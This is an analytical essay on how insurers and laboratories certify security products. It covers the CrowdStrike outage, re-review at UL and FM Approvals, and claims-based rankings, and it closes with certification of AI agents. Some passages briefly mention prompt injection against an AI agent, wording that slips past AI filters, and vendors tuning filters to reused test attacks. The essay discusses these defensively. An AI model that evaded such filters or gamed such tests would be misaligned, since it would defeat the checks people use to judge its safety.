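CrowdStrike won two designations in 2019, one for the service that imitates attackers and one for Falcon Complete. With Falcon Complete, CrowdStrike's staff manage a customer's protection using software on each computer. The insurers rated Falcon Complete highest on risk reduction, performance and efficiency, and one called it "a superb product".

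On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon sensors on Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the fault to a feature introduced that February to detect a new kind of attack. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st. The July update was the first to check for a specific value for the 21st input, so the sensor tried to read an input that did not exist, and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages, which could have limited the damage. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and the disruption reached hospitals and airlines.

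Falcon Complete relied on the same Falcon software, so the outage involved the designated product. It is less clear whether the designation addressed the risk. The panel's definition of cyber risk explicitly included business interruption, and the outage was a huge one, but the insurers were considering whether a product could reduce interruptions caused by something else. None of the six criteria Marsh lists covers damage caused by the security product itself, or how its vendor tests and releases updates. In 2019 the insurers could not have examined a feature that CrowdStrike added five years later, but they could have asked how updates reached customers and whether a customer could delay them.

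The implementation principle for Falcon Complete, which Marsh described as endeavouring to install Falcon agents on all supported devices, may have made matters worse for some customers. The principle is sensible protection against intruders, who look for the one unprotected computer. But on 19 July, customers who had followed it more fully had more of their Windows computers exposed to the faulty update.

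A more formal certification did not catch the problem either. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows version of its sensor through Microsoft's hardware certification programme, which includes extensive testing. Unlike the Cyber Catalyst designation, this certification involves laboratory tests, but according to CrowdStrike they use the update files that are current at the time. The file that caused the crashes came later, so customers' computers were running a combination of sensor and update file that the programme had not tested.

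The outage does not show that the insurers were wrong about Falcon Complete, since the service may have prevented more harm than it caused. Their claim that it "can be effective" is compatible with the outage, but the claim is so weak that almost any outcome would be compatible with it.

The insurers also paid for only a small part of the damage. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that cyber policies would cover no more than 10% to 20% of the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company, so a $1 million warranty would have covered little of it even if it had applied to outages as well as breaches. A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* cited industry sources who said the financial effect on insurers had been negligible. Insurers have a financial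 reason to choose products carefully, but only for the share of the losses their policies cover.

### IronNet and the vendor's finances

IronNet's troubles were financial and legal rather than technical. IronNet (2021) announced in January of that year that its Collective Defense platform had received the designation. The platform looked for suspicious activity on customers' networks and shared warnings among customers in real time. The company went public the same year. It later lost its listing on the New York Stock Exchange and faced a lawsuit accusing it of misleading investors about government contracts and revenue. Technical.ly's *DC Money Moves* reported that in a filing IronNet expressed substantial doubt about its ability to continue and warned that without more money it might need to file for bankruptcy or liquidation.

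The panel's "viability" criterion concerned successful use by clients, not whether the vendor would survive. A vendor can have satisfied clients but too few to pay its bills. The panel had asked applicants about revenue and investors, so the insurers may have looked at IronNet's finances, but the designation did not cover them. The insurers gave IronNet its highest ratings for performance metrics, efficiency and differentiation.

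The distinction is little comfort to a customer. Security software needs constant updates, and a network for sharing warnings becomes less useful as its members leave. One insurer had praised IronNet for "creating a collaborative intel platform", the feature that most depended on the company staying in business. A buyer who took the designation as a sign that they were unlikely to regret the purchase would have needed to check the company's accounts separately.

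### When everyone buys the same product

Companies usually suffer cyber losses at different times and for different reasons. But if they all depend on one product, a single fault or attack can hit them all at once, even if the product is a good choice for each company individually.

Claims from the 1,000 retailers described earlier cost the insurer $4 million a year, or $2 million once they all install the same filter. Suppose that once in 100 years the filter fails for everyone at once and 500 retailers each claim the usual $200,000. That year costs an extra $100 million, which averages $1 million a year. The insurer's expected cost is then $3 million a year, still less than before, but it needs enough capital or reinsurance to survive a year that costs about 25 times what it used to pay. If the shared failure happened more often than once in 50 years, the filter would cost the insurer more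 than it saved.

Using several filters changes an insurer's losses in the worst year more than its average losses. Suppose five equally good filters protect 200 retailers each and fail independently. Failures are then five times as frequent, but each costs $20 million instead of $100 million. The average loss is the same, but the insurer can survive a bad year much more easily.

These figures are invented, but insurers recognise the problem. *Five Lessons from the CrowdStrike Outage*, by CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, warned that the right steps for avoiding most risks may expose organisations to large-scale ones. It suggested that an insurer with fewer everyday losses may need to charge more to cover catastrophes. CrowdStrike had an estimated 20% of its market and worked with half of the Fortune 500, according to a reinsurance broker quoted by S&P Global. Some of its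 customers supplied many other companies, so the disruption spread to businesses that had never bought its software.

The outage was fairly mild for insurers. CyberCube initially estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, possibly the largest single loss in cyber insurance history but far below the extreme scenarios that insurers model. The 2025 attack on MUSE, check-in software that airlines share, followed a similar pattern. A CyberCube analyst told S&P Global (2025) that reinsurers closely watch this kind of event, in which one vendor's outage leads to many small and medium claims across dozens of insurers.

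There is no evidence that Cyber Catalyst itself made companies much more dependent on CrowdStrike. The programme was small, and its lists included competing products. But insurers have stronger ways to steer customers. On 5 June 2024, six weeks before the outage, CrowdStrike (2024) announced a programme that let insurers offer companies its Falcon platform at preferred rates. AXA XL and Beazley, two members of the Cyber Catalyst panel, took part. An insurer could reasonably expect a customer with Falcon to have fewer breaches, but each new Falcon customer also increased the number of companies that a single faulty update could stop.

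A certifier has to choose between naming the best product and listing several acceptable ones. Buyers would find a single recommendation more useful, but if they all followed it, they would all depend on the same vendor. A list is less informative but spreads the risk better, provided that the products don't share underlying components. The danger of relying on one vendor may be greater with AI filters, because an attacker who finds wording that gets past a popular filter can try it on every company that uses it.

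Slower updates would help against accidents like CrowdStrike's, and the company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates. But CyberCube noted that a customer that waits to install an update may be unprotected against a new attack.

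## What does periodic re-review add?

The Cyber Catalyst insurers approved CrowdStrike's Falcon Complete in 2019, five years before the update that crashed its customers' computers. Certifiers try to narrow such gaps through re-review, which means checking, on a schedule or after a change, that a certified product still deserves its certificate. Re-review is different from an annual round of applications, in which a panel could consider hundreds of new products without ever rechecking the ones it had already endorsed.

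### Did Cyber Catalyst check its winners again?

In its FAQ for the 2020 round, Marsh was asked how often the programme cycle would take place, and said it expected to review products "once a year". Each cycle started with a call for applications. The FAQ does not mention any re-review of products already designated, an expiry date, or a way for a product to lose its designation.

Marsh's further agreement with successful vendors may have covered these points, but few products, if any, seem to have lost their designation. The two rounds produced 32 designations, and Marsh still counted more than 30 in January 2021, so it had removed at most one by then. Marsh put a year on its lists, so buyers who checked could see how old the insurers' opinion was. By July 2024, the insurers' opinion of Falcon Complete was almost five years old, and there is no public sign that they had reconsidered it.

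### How UL and FM Approvals keep a mark valid

Two laboratories with roots in fire insurance have dealt with this problem for over a century. William Merrill, an electrical inspector, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago with money from two insurance associations and signed its first test report in March 1894. In its early years, UL mostly tested devices meant to stop or resist fire and devices that often caused it. FM Approvals, which belongs to the property insurer FM, traces its history to 1886 and now also certifies the cybersecurity of industrial control systems.

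To get the UL mark, a manufacturer first sends its product to UL's engineers, who test it against a standard. If it passes, UL writes a document describing the authorised construction, including the components. UL often inspects the first production run too. When it does, the factory may not ship products with the mark until it passes the inspection, according to UL Solutions' guide for manufacturers, *FUStart* (2023).

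Inspectors then keep returning, normally without warning. For electrical appliances and components, they usually visit at least four times a year. For life-safety products, the number of visits may depend on how many UL marks the manufacturer uses. UL Solutions (2023) tells its inspectors to pick samples at random, compare them with the authorised construction, and check the factory's test records and instruments. Some products also go back to the laboratory for testing. If an inspector finds a product that does not conform, the manufacturer must correct it, remove the mark or scrap it.

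FM Approvals' *Surveillance Audit Policy* promises audits "at a defined frequency" but gives no number. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, sets a minimum number of factory visits for the laboratories it recognises, which include UL and FM Approvals. They must visit a factory at least four times a year if it makes equipment for hazardous locations or if they suspect it is breaking the rules. The minimum is two for other factories that can show good quality control. The laboratories must also inspect a sample of each product by hand every two years, unless production has stopped.

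OSHA's 2019 directive required these visits to be unannounced. Until then, FM Approvals had scheduled audits with its customers for "courtesy and logistical reasons", one of its vice presidents explained in the company's *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020). It planned to make surprise visits only for products within OSHA's remit. Manufacturers generally pay for inspections, which gives laboratories a reason to offer fewer of them. On its marketing page *Follow-Up Inspections*, the rival laboratory Eurofins asks customers who qualify for two visits, "why should you pay for four?"

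A visit also establishes less than a buyer might assume. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2023) describes follow-up as solely a check on how the manufacturer ensures its products still conform. FM Approvals calls its audits a "sample-based assessment" of the manufacturer's processes. UL's terms forbid manufacturers to imply in advertising that UL is "endorsing" or "certifying" a product, although UL's guide calls the products "UL Certified".

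The rules about design changes are stricter. FM Approvals' *Approval Standard for Self Closing Faucets* (2019) covers taps for drawing flammable liquids from steel drums. A tap must open and close 20,000 times without leaking and survive a 30-minute fire. Once FM Approvals has approved it, the manufacturer may not change it without prior authorisation. The standard can also change, and a tap that does not meet the new edition by its effective date loses its approval.

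UL also requires manufacturers to submit changes before they use them on marked products. If UL has certified a product for use with particular equipment, its terms allow it to modify or end the certification when either one changes and the two no longer suit each other. Similarly, a change to an AI agent can make the filter that protects it inadequate, even if the filter has not changed.

Both laboratories can withdraw a mark. FM Approvals calls satisfactory field experience the "final test" of approval and may withdraw approval if a product performs badly in use. UL requires manufacturers to keep records of complaints and to promptly report any finding that a product could create a substantial hazard. If a manufacturer misuses the mark, UL may increase inspections at the applicant's expense or eventually withdraw certification. It can also take back unused labels, but this doesn't affect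 labels on products already sold.

Factory visits are necessary because a tap made later may differ from the one tested in the laboratory. Copies of a software release are identical, so a certifier could often compare digital fingerprints to check that the installed software matches the tested version, though this is harder if the software runs on the vendor's own servers. The bigger problem with software is that the vendor may replace the tested version a month later. For AI tools, the laboratories' rules on design changes are therefore probably more useful than their inspection schedules.

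### How quickly a test result goes out of date

Suppose a laboratory tests the retailer's filter, and the vendor then releases an update at the end of every month. Suppose also that each update has a 5% chance, a figure invented for illustration, of changing the filter so much that the test result no longer holds. The probability that the result still holds after *n* updates is 0.95 to the power of *n*, which is 86% after three months and 54% after twelve.

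The table shows what happens if updates are more frequent, rarer or larger.

| Updates after the test | Result still holds after 3 months | Result still holds after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 5% risk each | 86% | 54% |
| Weekly, 5% risk each | 51% | 7% |
| Quarterly, 5% risk each | 95% | 81% |
| Quarterly, each combining three monthly updates | 86% | 54% |
| Monthly, 5% risk each, except for one major update with a 30% risk in month six | 86% | 40% |

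Updating a tool less often helps only if the tool changes less overall. After a year, a tool updated every three months is no safer than one that received the same changes monthly. A single major update, such as a new underlying model, can undermine the certification result as much as several months of small fixes.

These figures assume that the risk from each update does not depend on what happened with earlier ones, and that a result never becomes valid again without a new test. The first assumption is doubtful, because some vendors are more careful than others. If half of them had no risk and the other half had a 10% risk per update, the average risk for the first update would still be 5%, but 64% of the results would hold after a year instead of 54%. The failures would also be concentrated among the careless vendors, and a certifier that knew which vendors these were could test them more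 often. UL similarly inspects factories with poor records more often, and OSHA requires at least four visits a year where a laboratory suspects problems.

By the same arithmetic, a buyer who consults the certificate at a random moment has a 77% chance of finding a result that still holds if the test is annual, and a 95% chance if it is quarterly. This assumes that each test catches every failure, and that the vendor then fixes the filter or loses the certificate. In this example, quarterly testing would remove most of the risk that the result no longer holds, for about four times the testing cost.

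### By date, by event or continuously

Re-review by date is easy to plan and does not depend on the vendor to report anything. For example, the AI agent certification AIUC-1 requires tests every quarter, and a FORTIFIED designation for a storm-resistant building in the United States expires unless the owner renews it. Re-review by date also catches a problem that rules about product changes would miss, because attackers may learn to get past a filter that has not changed. But a fault can go unnoticed until the next date, or for longer if the certifier skips the check, as TRUSTe did more than 1,000 times.

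Re-review after an event responds faster to the changes that matter most, such as a new model version, a serious incident or a new tool for the agent. If the retailer lets its agent change delivery addresses as well as issue refunds, a successful injection can do more harm, so the certifier should look again before the annual review. However, someone has to decide in advance which events trigger a re-review. The file that caused CrowdStrike's 2024 crashes was not a new version of the sensor, so it did not trigger Microsoft's certification tests. The vendor is also usually the first to know about a change, and may be tempted to call it minor if it fears losing its certificate.

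With continuous monitoring, the certifier might send harmless test attacks through the live filter every day and record its settings. It could then learn within a day that the retailer had switched the filter off, which an annual laboratory test would miss. But the certifier would need permanent access to a working system, which many customers would hesitate to grant. Automated tests also mostly repeat attacks the certifier already knows, and they cannot show whether the vendor's managers take warnings seriously.

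Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the leading AI developers to combine three kinds of review. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals, because these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would cover things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration. This division seems sensible for a filter too, although a small vendor could probably not afford all three.

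### Certificates that lapse by themselves

Even with frequent checks, a certificate normally remains valid until someone withdraws it. Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 to reverse this. They argue that changes to a model, to the software around it or to users' behaviour can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should therefore list the assumptions it depends on and the conditions under which it is valid, and it should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. (Their co-authors include staff of UL Solutions and of the company behind AIUC-1, both of which would benefit from more demand for audits.)

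A certificate for the retailer's filter might state that version 4.2 blocked 92% of the attacks in a named test set. The finding would be valid as long as the vendor kept the same model inside the filter, every message and attachment passed through it, and the agent had only the tools on a list. If the retailer added a tool that was not on the list, the certificate would stop applying to that retailer immediately, without a hearing. UL, by contrast, decides when a manufacturer must stop using the mark after a standard changes.

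Periodic re-review prevents a busy or reluctant certifier from keeping an outdated certificate in force by doing nothing. The retailer would also learn which of its decisions could invalidate the certificate, much as Cyber Catalyst's implementation principles gave customers guidance on how to use a product.

But somebody still has to notice when a condition has failed. Software can compare version numbers or check a list of tools every hour, but it cannot easily check a condition such as "attackers have no reliable way past the filter", which may matter more. A certifier that includes only conditions software can check will miss some of the ways its finding could become wrong.

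Conditions can also be too strict. In the monthly example, a certificate that lapsed at every update would discard a sound result 19 times out of 20, and buyers would soon learn to ignore the lapses. If the certificate stayed valid all year regardless of updates, there would be a 46% chance that it no longer described the filter by the end of the year. A certifier could instead have the vendor rerun a short automated test after each update, and let the certificate lapse only if the score falls or the vendor replaces the model.

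A manufacturer of taps can wait for FM Approvals to authorise a new part, but a filter vendor that has just discovered a new attack should not leave its customers exposed for weeks to keep its certificate. Any workable scheme would need to let vendors release urgent fixes first and have them tested afterwards, even though urgent fixes are more likely than most updates to contain mistakes.

### What no amount of re-review can repair

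Repeating a test does not help if the certifier chose the wrong criterion. Even if TRUSTe had rechecked every website on time, its privacy rules would still have allowed a site to flood its users with e-mail. Factory inspections have the same limitation, because a product can match its authorised design even if the design is poor. FM Approvals has two partial remedies. It can refuse a tap that meets every written requirement if something else harms its performance, and it can rewrite the standard and require approved products to comply. Both remedies depend on someone noticing harm that the original test did not measure, so field reports and insurers' claims data may be more useful than another test.

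An unrepresentative test causes a similar problem. Suppose the filter stops 95% of the attacks that arrive in chat messages but only 40% of those hidden in attachments, and real attackers use each route half the time. The filter stops 67.5% of attacks overall, but a laboratory that tests only chat messages will report 95% in January and every month after. More tests of this kind would make the laboratory more certain of the 95%, and the retailer might reasonably but wrongly be reassured by the steady results.

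Re-review can make matters worse if the vendor learns the test. Each time a laboratory reuses the same attacks, the vendor has another chance to work out what they are and adjust the filter to block them. The filter's score then rises, but customers are no safer because it performs no better against other attacks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

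UL guards against cheating by choosing the samples itself, sometimes from shops, and forbidding manufacturers to modify them afterwards. An AI certifier could similarly buy access to the filter as an ordinary customer, so that the vendor could not prepare a special version. It would also have to write new attacks for each round and keep them secret. But a lower score could then mean either that the filter had got worse or that the attacks had got harder. To find out which, the certifier could keep a copy of the version it last tested, if the vendor allows it, and run both versions against the new attacks.

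## Do endorsed or highly rated products lead to fewer losses?

No published study appears to compare the losses of companies that used Cyber Catalyst products with those of companies that did not. Marsh still uses the name, but the "Cyber catalyst report" announced in its *Rising third-party risks and persistent ransomware threats drive increased cybersecurity investments* (2025) was a survey of more than 2,200 cyber risk leaders, not a study of the designated products. Evidence on whether choosing such products reduces losses therefore has to come from other products, practices and certificates.

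The most convincing test would be to give a product to a randomly chosen half of a group of companies and compare the number of claims from each half. No insurer seems to have published such a test. Insurers have instead compared customers who chose a product with customers who chose another product or none. These comparisons are more useful if they account for other differences between the groups, and much less useful if they include only companies that had a loss, because a popular product will appear in many claims even if it is safe.

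### At-Bay's rankings

At-Bay, a US cyber insurer, ranks products by how often customers who use them make claims. It learns which products a company has from its insurance application and from external scans of its systems before and during the policy. For its e-mail rankings, it calculates how often each product's users make claims that began with an e-mail, and sets the average at 100. A score of 63 means claims were 37% less frequent than average.

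The first edition, Tyra's *Ranking Email Security Solutions*, used claims from mid-2018 to May 2022 and about 40,000 policies. At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings* (2024) used more than 55,000 policy-years. The next edition, announced in At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025), used more than 100,000 policy-years from 2021 to the first quarter of 2025. The table shows how six e-mail filters did in each edition. The 2025 column comes from the announcement and At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*, neither of which gives scores.

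| Product | First edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimecast | 78 | 63 | In the top three |
| Sophos | 85 | 164 (small sample) | First |
| Intermedia | 89 | 102 (small sample) | Claims roughly doubled in a year |
| Appriver | 94 | 134 | Claims roughly doubled in a year |
| Proofpoint | 106 | 89 | In the top three |
| Barracuda | 118 | 128 | Outside the top three |

Mimecast ranked first in the first two editions. Sophos ranked second in the first edition, last in the 2024 edition and first in the 2025 edition. Sophos may have improved its product, or its customers may have changed. But the 2024 edition warned that its Sophos sample was small, so a handful of claims may have determined whether Sophos scored well or badly.

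Outsiders can't easily check how much of this is chance. At-Bay called the differences in the 2024 edition statistically significant, but published no margins of error and no number of customers or claims for each product. The average claim frequency, 0.116%, looks like an annual rate but probably isn't one. At that rate, 55,000 policy-years would produce about 64 e-mail claims. But At-Bay helped customers recover more than $61 million from financial fraud in 18 months. At the average theft of $219,000, that would take about 280 cases. The scores are useful for comparing products, but the percentages are unreliable for estimating a company's own risk.

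Results for e-mail services have been steadier than those for filters. Among customers with no separate filter, those using Google Workspace had the fewest claims in the first two editions, and Google kept its lead over Microsoft 365 in the third. At-Bay's two explanations are that Google switches on more protections by default and that attackers may concentrate on Microsoft because more companies use it. A company that moved to Google would benefit from both, but the second benefit would disappear if everyone moved. Google's lead has also shrunk. Claims among its customers were 54% below average in the 2024 edition but 29% below in At-Bay's summary of the 2025 edition, after tripling in a year.

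The 2025 edition also ranked virtual private networks (VPNs), which let employees reach a company's network from outside. Companies that used VPNs from Cisco or Citrix were 6.8 times more likely to suffer a ransomware attack than companies with no detectable VPN. The comparison is a poor one because a company with no VPN may be a five-person office with little worth attacking. Tyra had refused to make a similar comparison in the first edition, where companies with an e-mail filter had more claims than companies without one. Tyra explained that many of the companies without a filter were probably too small to interest attackers. Neither the announcement nor the summary of the 2025 edition mentions adjusting the VPN figures for company size.

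Comparing VPNs with each other is fairer. Companies that ran other VPNs on their own premises had 3.7 times the risk of companies with no VPN. If the figure for Cisco and Citrix uses the same baseline, their users had about 1.8 times the risk of other on-premise VPN users, which might still matter to a buyer.

In the following year, the most conspicuous product was a different one. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) traced one in three ransomware claims in 2025 to devices made by SonicWall. This is a share of claims, not a rate, so it could partly reflect how many customers owned the devices. But there is also good evidence that attackers sought them out. A criminal group called Akira began a campaign in July 2025, and 86% of its victims that year had a SonicWall device. A company that had replaced its Cisco VPN with a SonicWall one because of the 2024 claims would have moved into the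 path of the attack. (At-Bay's own advice was to give up on-premise VPNs altogether, which would have worked better.)

At-Bay has been fairly open about how quickly its findings go out of date, saying that e-mail products it previously recommended as highly effective were not keeping up with current fraud. It also changed its prices based on its first ranking. According to Tyra, a typical company could have saved as much as 50% on its premium by using the best product in its category. At-Bay thus made a much firmer commitment than the Cyber Catalyst panel, which did not agree to any benefits in advance.

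### The service that At-Bay recommends and sells

In its later reports, At-Bay favours managed detection and response (MDR), in which specialists watch a customer's systems around the clock and step in when they see an intruder. In the 2025 announcement, At-Bay called MDR the most effective control against ransomware and disclosed that it sells an MDR service. The summary of its findings recommends "MDR for Email", which At-Bay also sells.

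The 2026 report has two main pieces of evidence for MDR. First, every company that Akira attacked but failed to encrypt had MDR, whereas 60% of Akira's victims had leading detection software on their computers. At-Bay concludes that MDR's constant monitoring prevented the encryption. This is plausible, because two thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends, when a company without MDR might have nobody watching. But the report doesn't give the number of encrypted companies that also had MDR. If 10 companies escaped encryption and all had MDR, that would be strong evidence for the service if no encrypted company had it, but much weaker evidence if 90 of them did.

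The second piece of evidence is that no customer of At-Bay's own MDR service made an Akira claim in 2025. A buyer would need to know how many such customers there were to interpret this. If there were 300, and one in 300 ordinary policyholders made an Akira claim (both numbers are invented), there would be a 37% chance of no claims even if the service did nothing. The report also gives the service a "99.999% incident avoidance rate" without defining an avoided incident.

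At-Bay pays for its customers' ransomware losses, so it has a strong reason to sell them something that works. It also praised filters made by other companies. But it gains from MDR sales too, and it alone holds the data and chooses which comparisons to publish. An outside researcher with the same records could settle much of this by counting attacks and encryptions among customers with no MDR, with At-Bay's MDR, and with a rival's.

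Munich Re, a member of the Cyber Catalyst panel, may soon own these records. According to Realtid's *Försäkringsjätte fyndar*, Munich Re announced on 19 August 2026 that it was buying At-Bay, valuing the company at $575 million. The insurer expects to complete the purchase in the first quarter of 2027.

### Marsh McLennan's study of practices

Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, compared security practices rather than brands. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, matched customers' answers to a long security questionnaire with incidents reported between November 2020 and November 2021. These included paid claims and also notices of events that caused no insured loss. The analysts turned each answer into a yes or a no, and then calculated a "signal strength" for each question:

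signal strength = (probability of an incident without the control) ÷ (probability of an incident with it)

A value of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often. Automated hardening, which uses software to impose secure settings on computers and restore those settings if someone changes them, had the highest value, 5.58. This surprised the analysts, because insurers usually asked first about other controls, such as multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login.

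Hardening is a practice that many companies can carry out with tools they already own. The question was whether a company's tools "enforce and redeploy" its settings, not which tools it had bought. A panel that designates products could endorse a configuration tool, but the designation would not show whether a customer had used the tool to enforce its settings.

The ratio of 5.58 also depends on a small group, the 4% of responding companies that did not have automated hardening. If the report's overall incident rate of 9.6% applies to all the companies that answered, about 8% of those with hardening had an incident, compared with 45% of those without. In a group of 1,000 companies, 40 would lack hardening and 18 of those would have had an incident. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, but companies that lacked something 96% of their peers had may well have been badly run in other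 ways.

A high signal strength also doesn't mean that a control would prevent the most incidents overall. For each control, the last column of this table shows how many incidents 1,000 companies would avoid if they all adopted it, on the generous assumption that the control caused the whole difference. The first two columns of figures are Marsh McLennan's, and the last is calculated from them and the 9.6% rate.

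| Control | Companies that had it | Signal strength | Incidents avoided if all had it (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening | 96% | 5.58 | 15 |
| Managing administrator rights on each computer | 35% | 2.92 | 53 |
| Aiming to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 | 46 |
| Sending staff fake phishing e-mails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | 7 |

Most companies that read about hardening already had it. They would learn more from the second and third rows because far more companies lack those controls, although their signals are weaker.

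The MFA results are a reason not to read any of these ratios as the effect of a control. Companies that required MFA for administrators had a signal strength of 0.85 on that question, so they had incidents slightly more often than companies that did not. Marsh McLennan sensibly treated this as no discernible effect, since it is hard to see how a second login step would cause incidents. By the same reasoning, a ratio above one doesn't necessarily mean that a control helps. Companies that answered yes to all three MFA questions did better, with a combined ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan attributes this to the protection that broad use of MFA provides, but a company that applies MFA everywhere is probably thorough about other controls too.

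### The 2025 follow-up

Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise with newer data on thousands of organisations, as Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes. It found smaller differences, partly because it asked more detailed questions. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reported that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Companies whose MFA resisted phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with weaker MFA. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations covered by detection software was associated with a further 10% reduction in the likelihood of a breach.

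A security control becomes a less useful signal once nearly every company has it. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* put MFA adoption at close to 90% to 100%, so the analysts had to ask which kind of MFA a company used, not just whether it had it. A certificate that nearly every vendor holds would likewise do little to distinguish between vendors.

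The result for rehearsals is more surprising, because a rehearsal teaches a company what to do after an attacker gets in and so should mainly reduce the cost of a breach, not the chance of one. Thomas Reagan of Marsh suggested that planning has secondary benefits, such as better security habits and stronger controls. Companies that already have good habits and strong controls may also be more likely to hold rehearsals. In that case, a careless company that copied only the rehearsals would see little improvement.

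The published ranking is not entirely stable either. Musselwhite (2025) reported at the time that response planning came fourth and did not mention hardening among the controls above it. Marsh McLennan's announcement now lists response planning fifth, below hardening.

### Careful companies and their products

All these comparisons are subject to confounding. Careful companies choose different products from careless ones, and they would have fewer losses whichever products they used.

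The 1,000 retailers described earlier show how large the effect can be. Half are careful, with one claim per 100 policy-years, and half are careless, with three. Suppose a vendor sells a filter that does nothing, and 80% of the careful retailers buy it but only 20% of the careless ones. The 500 buyers are then 400 careful retailers, who make four claims a year between them, and 100 careless ones, who make three, for a total of seven. The 500 non-buyers make 13. The filter appears to reduce claims by 46%, which is more than Mimecast's 37% lead over the average in At-Bay's 2024 edition.

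A larger sample would not fix this. With 100,000 retailers, the gap would still be 46%, and the insurer would be more confident in it. Tyra argued that the statistical significance of At-Bay's data averages out the differences between customers' systems. Averaging removes only the differences that are unrelated to which product a customer chose.

It helps to compare similar companies. If the insurer compared careful buyers with careful non-buyers, it would find one claim per 100 in both groups and conclude that the filter was useless. At-Bay's first edition made a similar comparison by adjusting its figures for company size, industry and geography, though it does not show the calculation. Size matters a lot, since companies with more than $100 million in revenue had three times the e-mail claims of the smallest companies in early 2024. The 2024 edition also refers to a "normalized" claim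 frequency but does not list what it adjusted for. Neither edition reports adjusting for how careful a company was, which is harder to observe than its revenue.

Marsh McLennan's 2023 study assessed each control separately, without adjusting for the others or, apparently, for industry. In education, 18.8% of organisations had an incident, compared with 7.0% in manufacturing. Fewer educational organisations had advanced protection on their computers or sent fake phishing e-mails, and the report attributes the higher incident rate to such gaps. But universities also have open networks and thousands of students, which could lead to more incidents whatever software they buy. Some of the link between those two controls and fewer incidents may therefore come from comparing schools with factories. This explanation works less well for hardening, which was slightly more common in education than in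 retail.

Tyra did not adjust for how customers had configured their filters, arguing that a product that does well in a laboratory is not good if customers keep setting it up badly. The argument is reasonable for a typical buyer, who will probably make the typical mistakes, but less relevant to a company with a skilled security team. The one configuration error that At-Bay measured, which lets attackers send e-mail around the filter, does not explain At-Bay's ranking. At-Bay found the error at 11.3% of Proofpoint's customers and only 5.8% of Appriver's, yet Proofpoint's customers had fewer claims.

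Confounding is a much smaller problem for an insurer than for a buyer. If Mimecast's customers make fewer claims because they are careful, the insurer can still profitably offer them a lower price, since it only needs the product to identify good customers. A company deciding whether to switch to Mimecast needs to know whether the product itself prevents losses, because switching will not make its staff more careful. An insurer's discount is therefore weaker evidence that a product works than it first appears.

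An insurer could cheaply separate the two explanations by first offering a product to a random subset of its customers. In 2025 At-Bay launched a fraud-detection tool that many of its policyholders can use at no extra cost. At-Bay reports that the tool protected 40% of enrolled accounts against an active attack, but the e-mails it flagged might not have led to losses. If At-Bay had offered the tool to a random half of its customers for the first year, the difference in claims between the two halves would have shown the effect of the offer.

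### FORTIFIED roofs and Cyber Essentials

The evidence on losses is better for building certificates. FORTIFIED is a construction standard from the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety, a research organisation funded by US property insurers. The basic level covers the roof, which needs stronger nails, reinforced edges and a sealed deck that keeps rain out if the wind strips off the shingles. The next level adds protection for windows and doors, and the highest adds stronger connections from the roof down to the foundation. An independent evaluator documents the work, and the designation lasts five years.

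In September 2020, Hurricane Sally struck the Alabama coast, where many homes had the FORTIFIED designation. Researchers at the University of Alabama compared insurance claims and reported in 2025 that FORTIFIED homes had 55% to 74% fewer claims than conventional ones, and their claims were 14% to 40% smaller. The homes were not a random sample. For instance, many FORTIFIED homes are new, and newer houses tend to survive storms better regardless of certification.

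There are still good reasons to take this result more seriously than a ranking of e-mail filters. Hurricanes hit careful and careless owners alike, and a roof works without the owner having to switch it on. Engineers can explain how each requirement keeps out wind or water, and the institute tests full-size houses in a wind tunnel. Wind also doesn't adapt to get around the standard, as attackers do with a popular filter.

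Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the UK government, is closer to the retailer's situation. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user access and defences against malware. To be certified, an organisation fills in a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, and it must recertify every year. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on technical tests.

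The government's best-known figure is that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without. Officials usually quote it without a sample size, a period or any adjustment for the kind of organisation. A 92% reduction means that organisations without the controls claim more than 12 times as often, which is far above the ratio of 5.58 for the strongest single control in Marsh McLennan's study. If the certified organisations were also smaller or had more careful managers, the figure would include the effects of those differences too.

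The certificate is likely to bring some benefit, since secure settings and quick updates were among the practices with the strongest signals in Marsh McLennan's data. But an organisation that gets it should not expect its claims to fall by 92%, particularly if it already had most of the controls.

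## Who certifies AI agents and AI safety tools now?

Vendors can already get AI agents certified, and in at least one case the certificate led to an insurance policy, though agents are too new to have a claims record like that of FORTIFIED roofs. The certifier in that case was the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind AIUC-1. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, the company's founders are Rune Kvist, an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of the AI safety research organisation METR. They have raised about €47 million.

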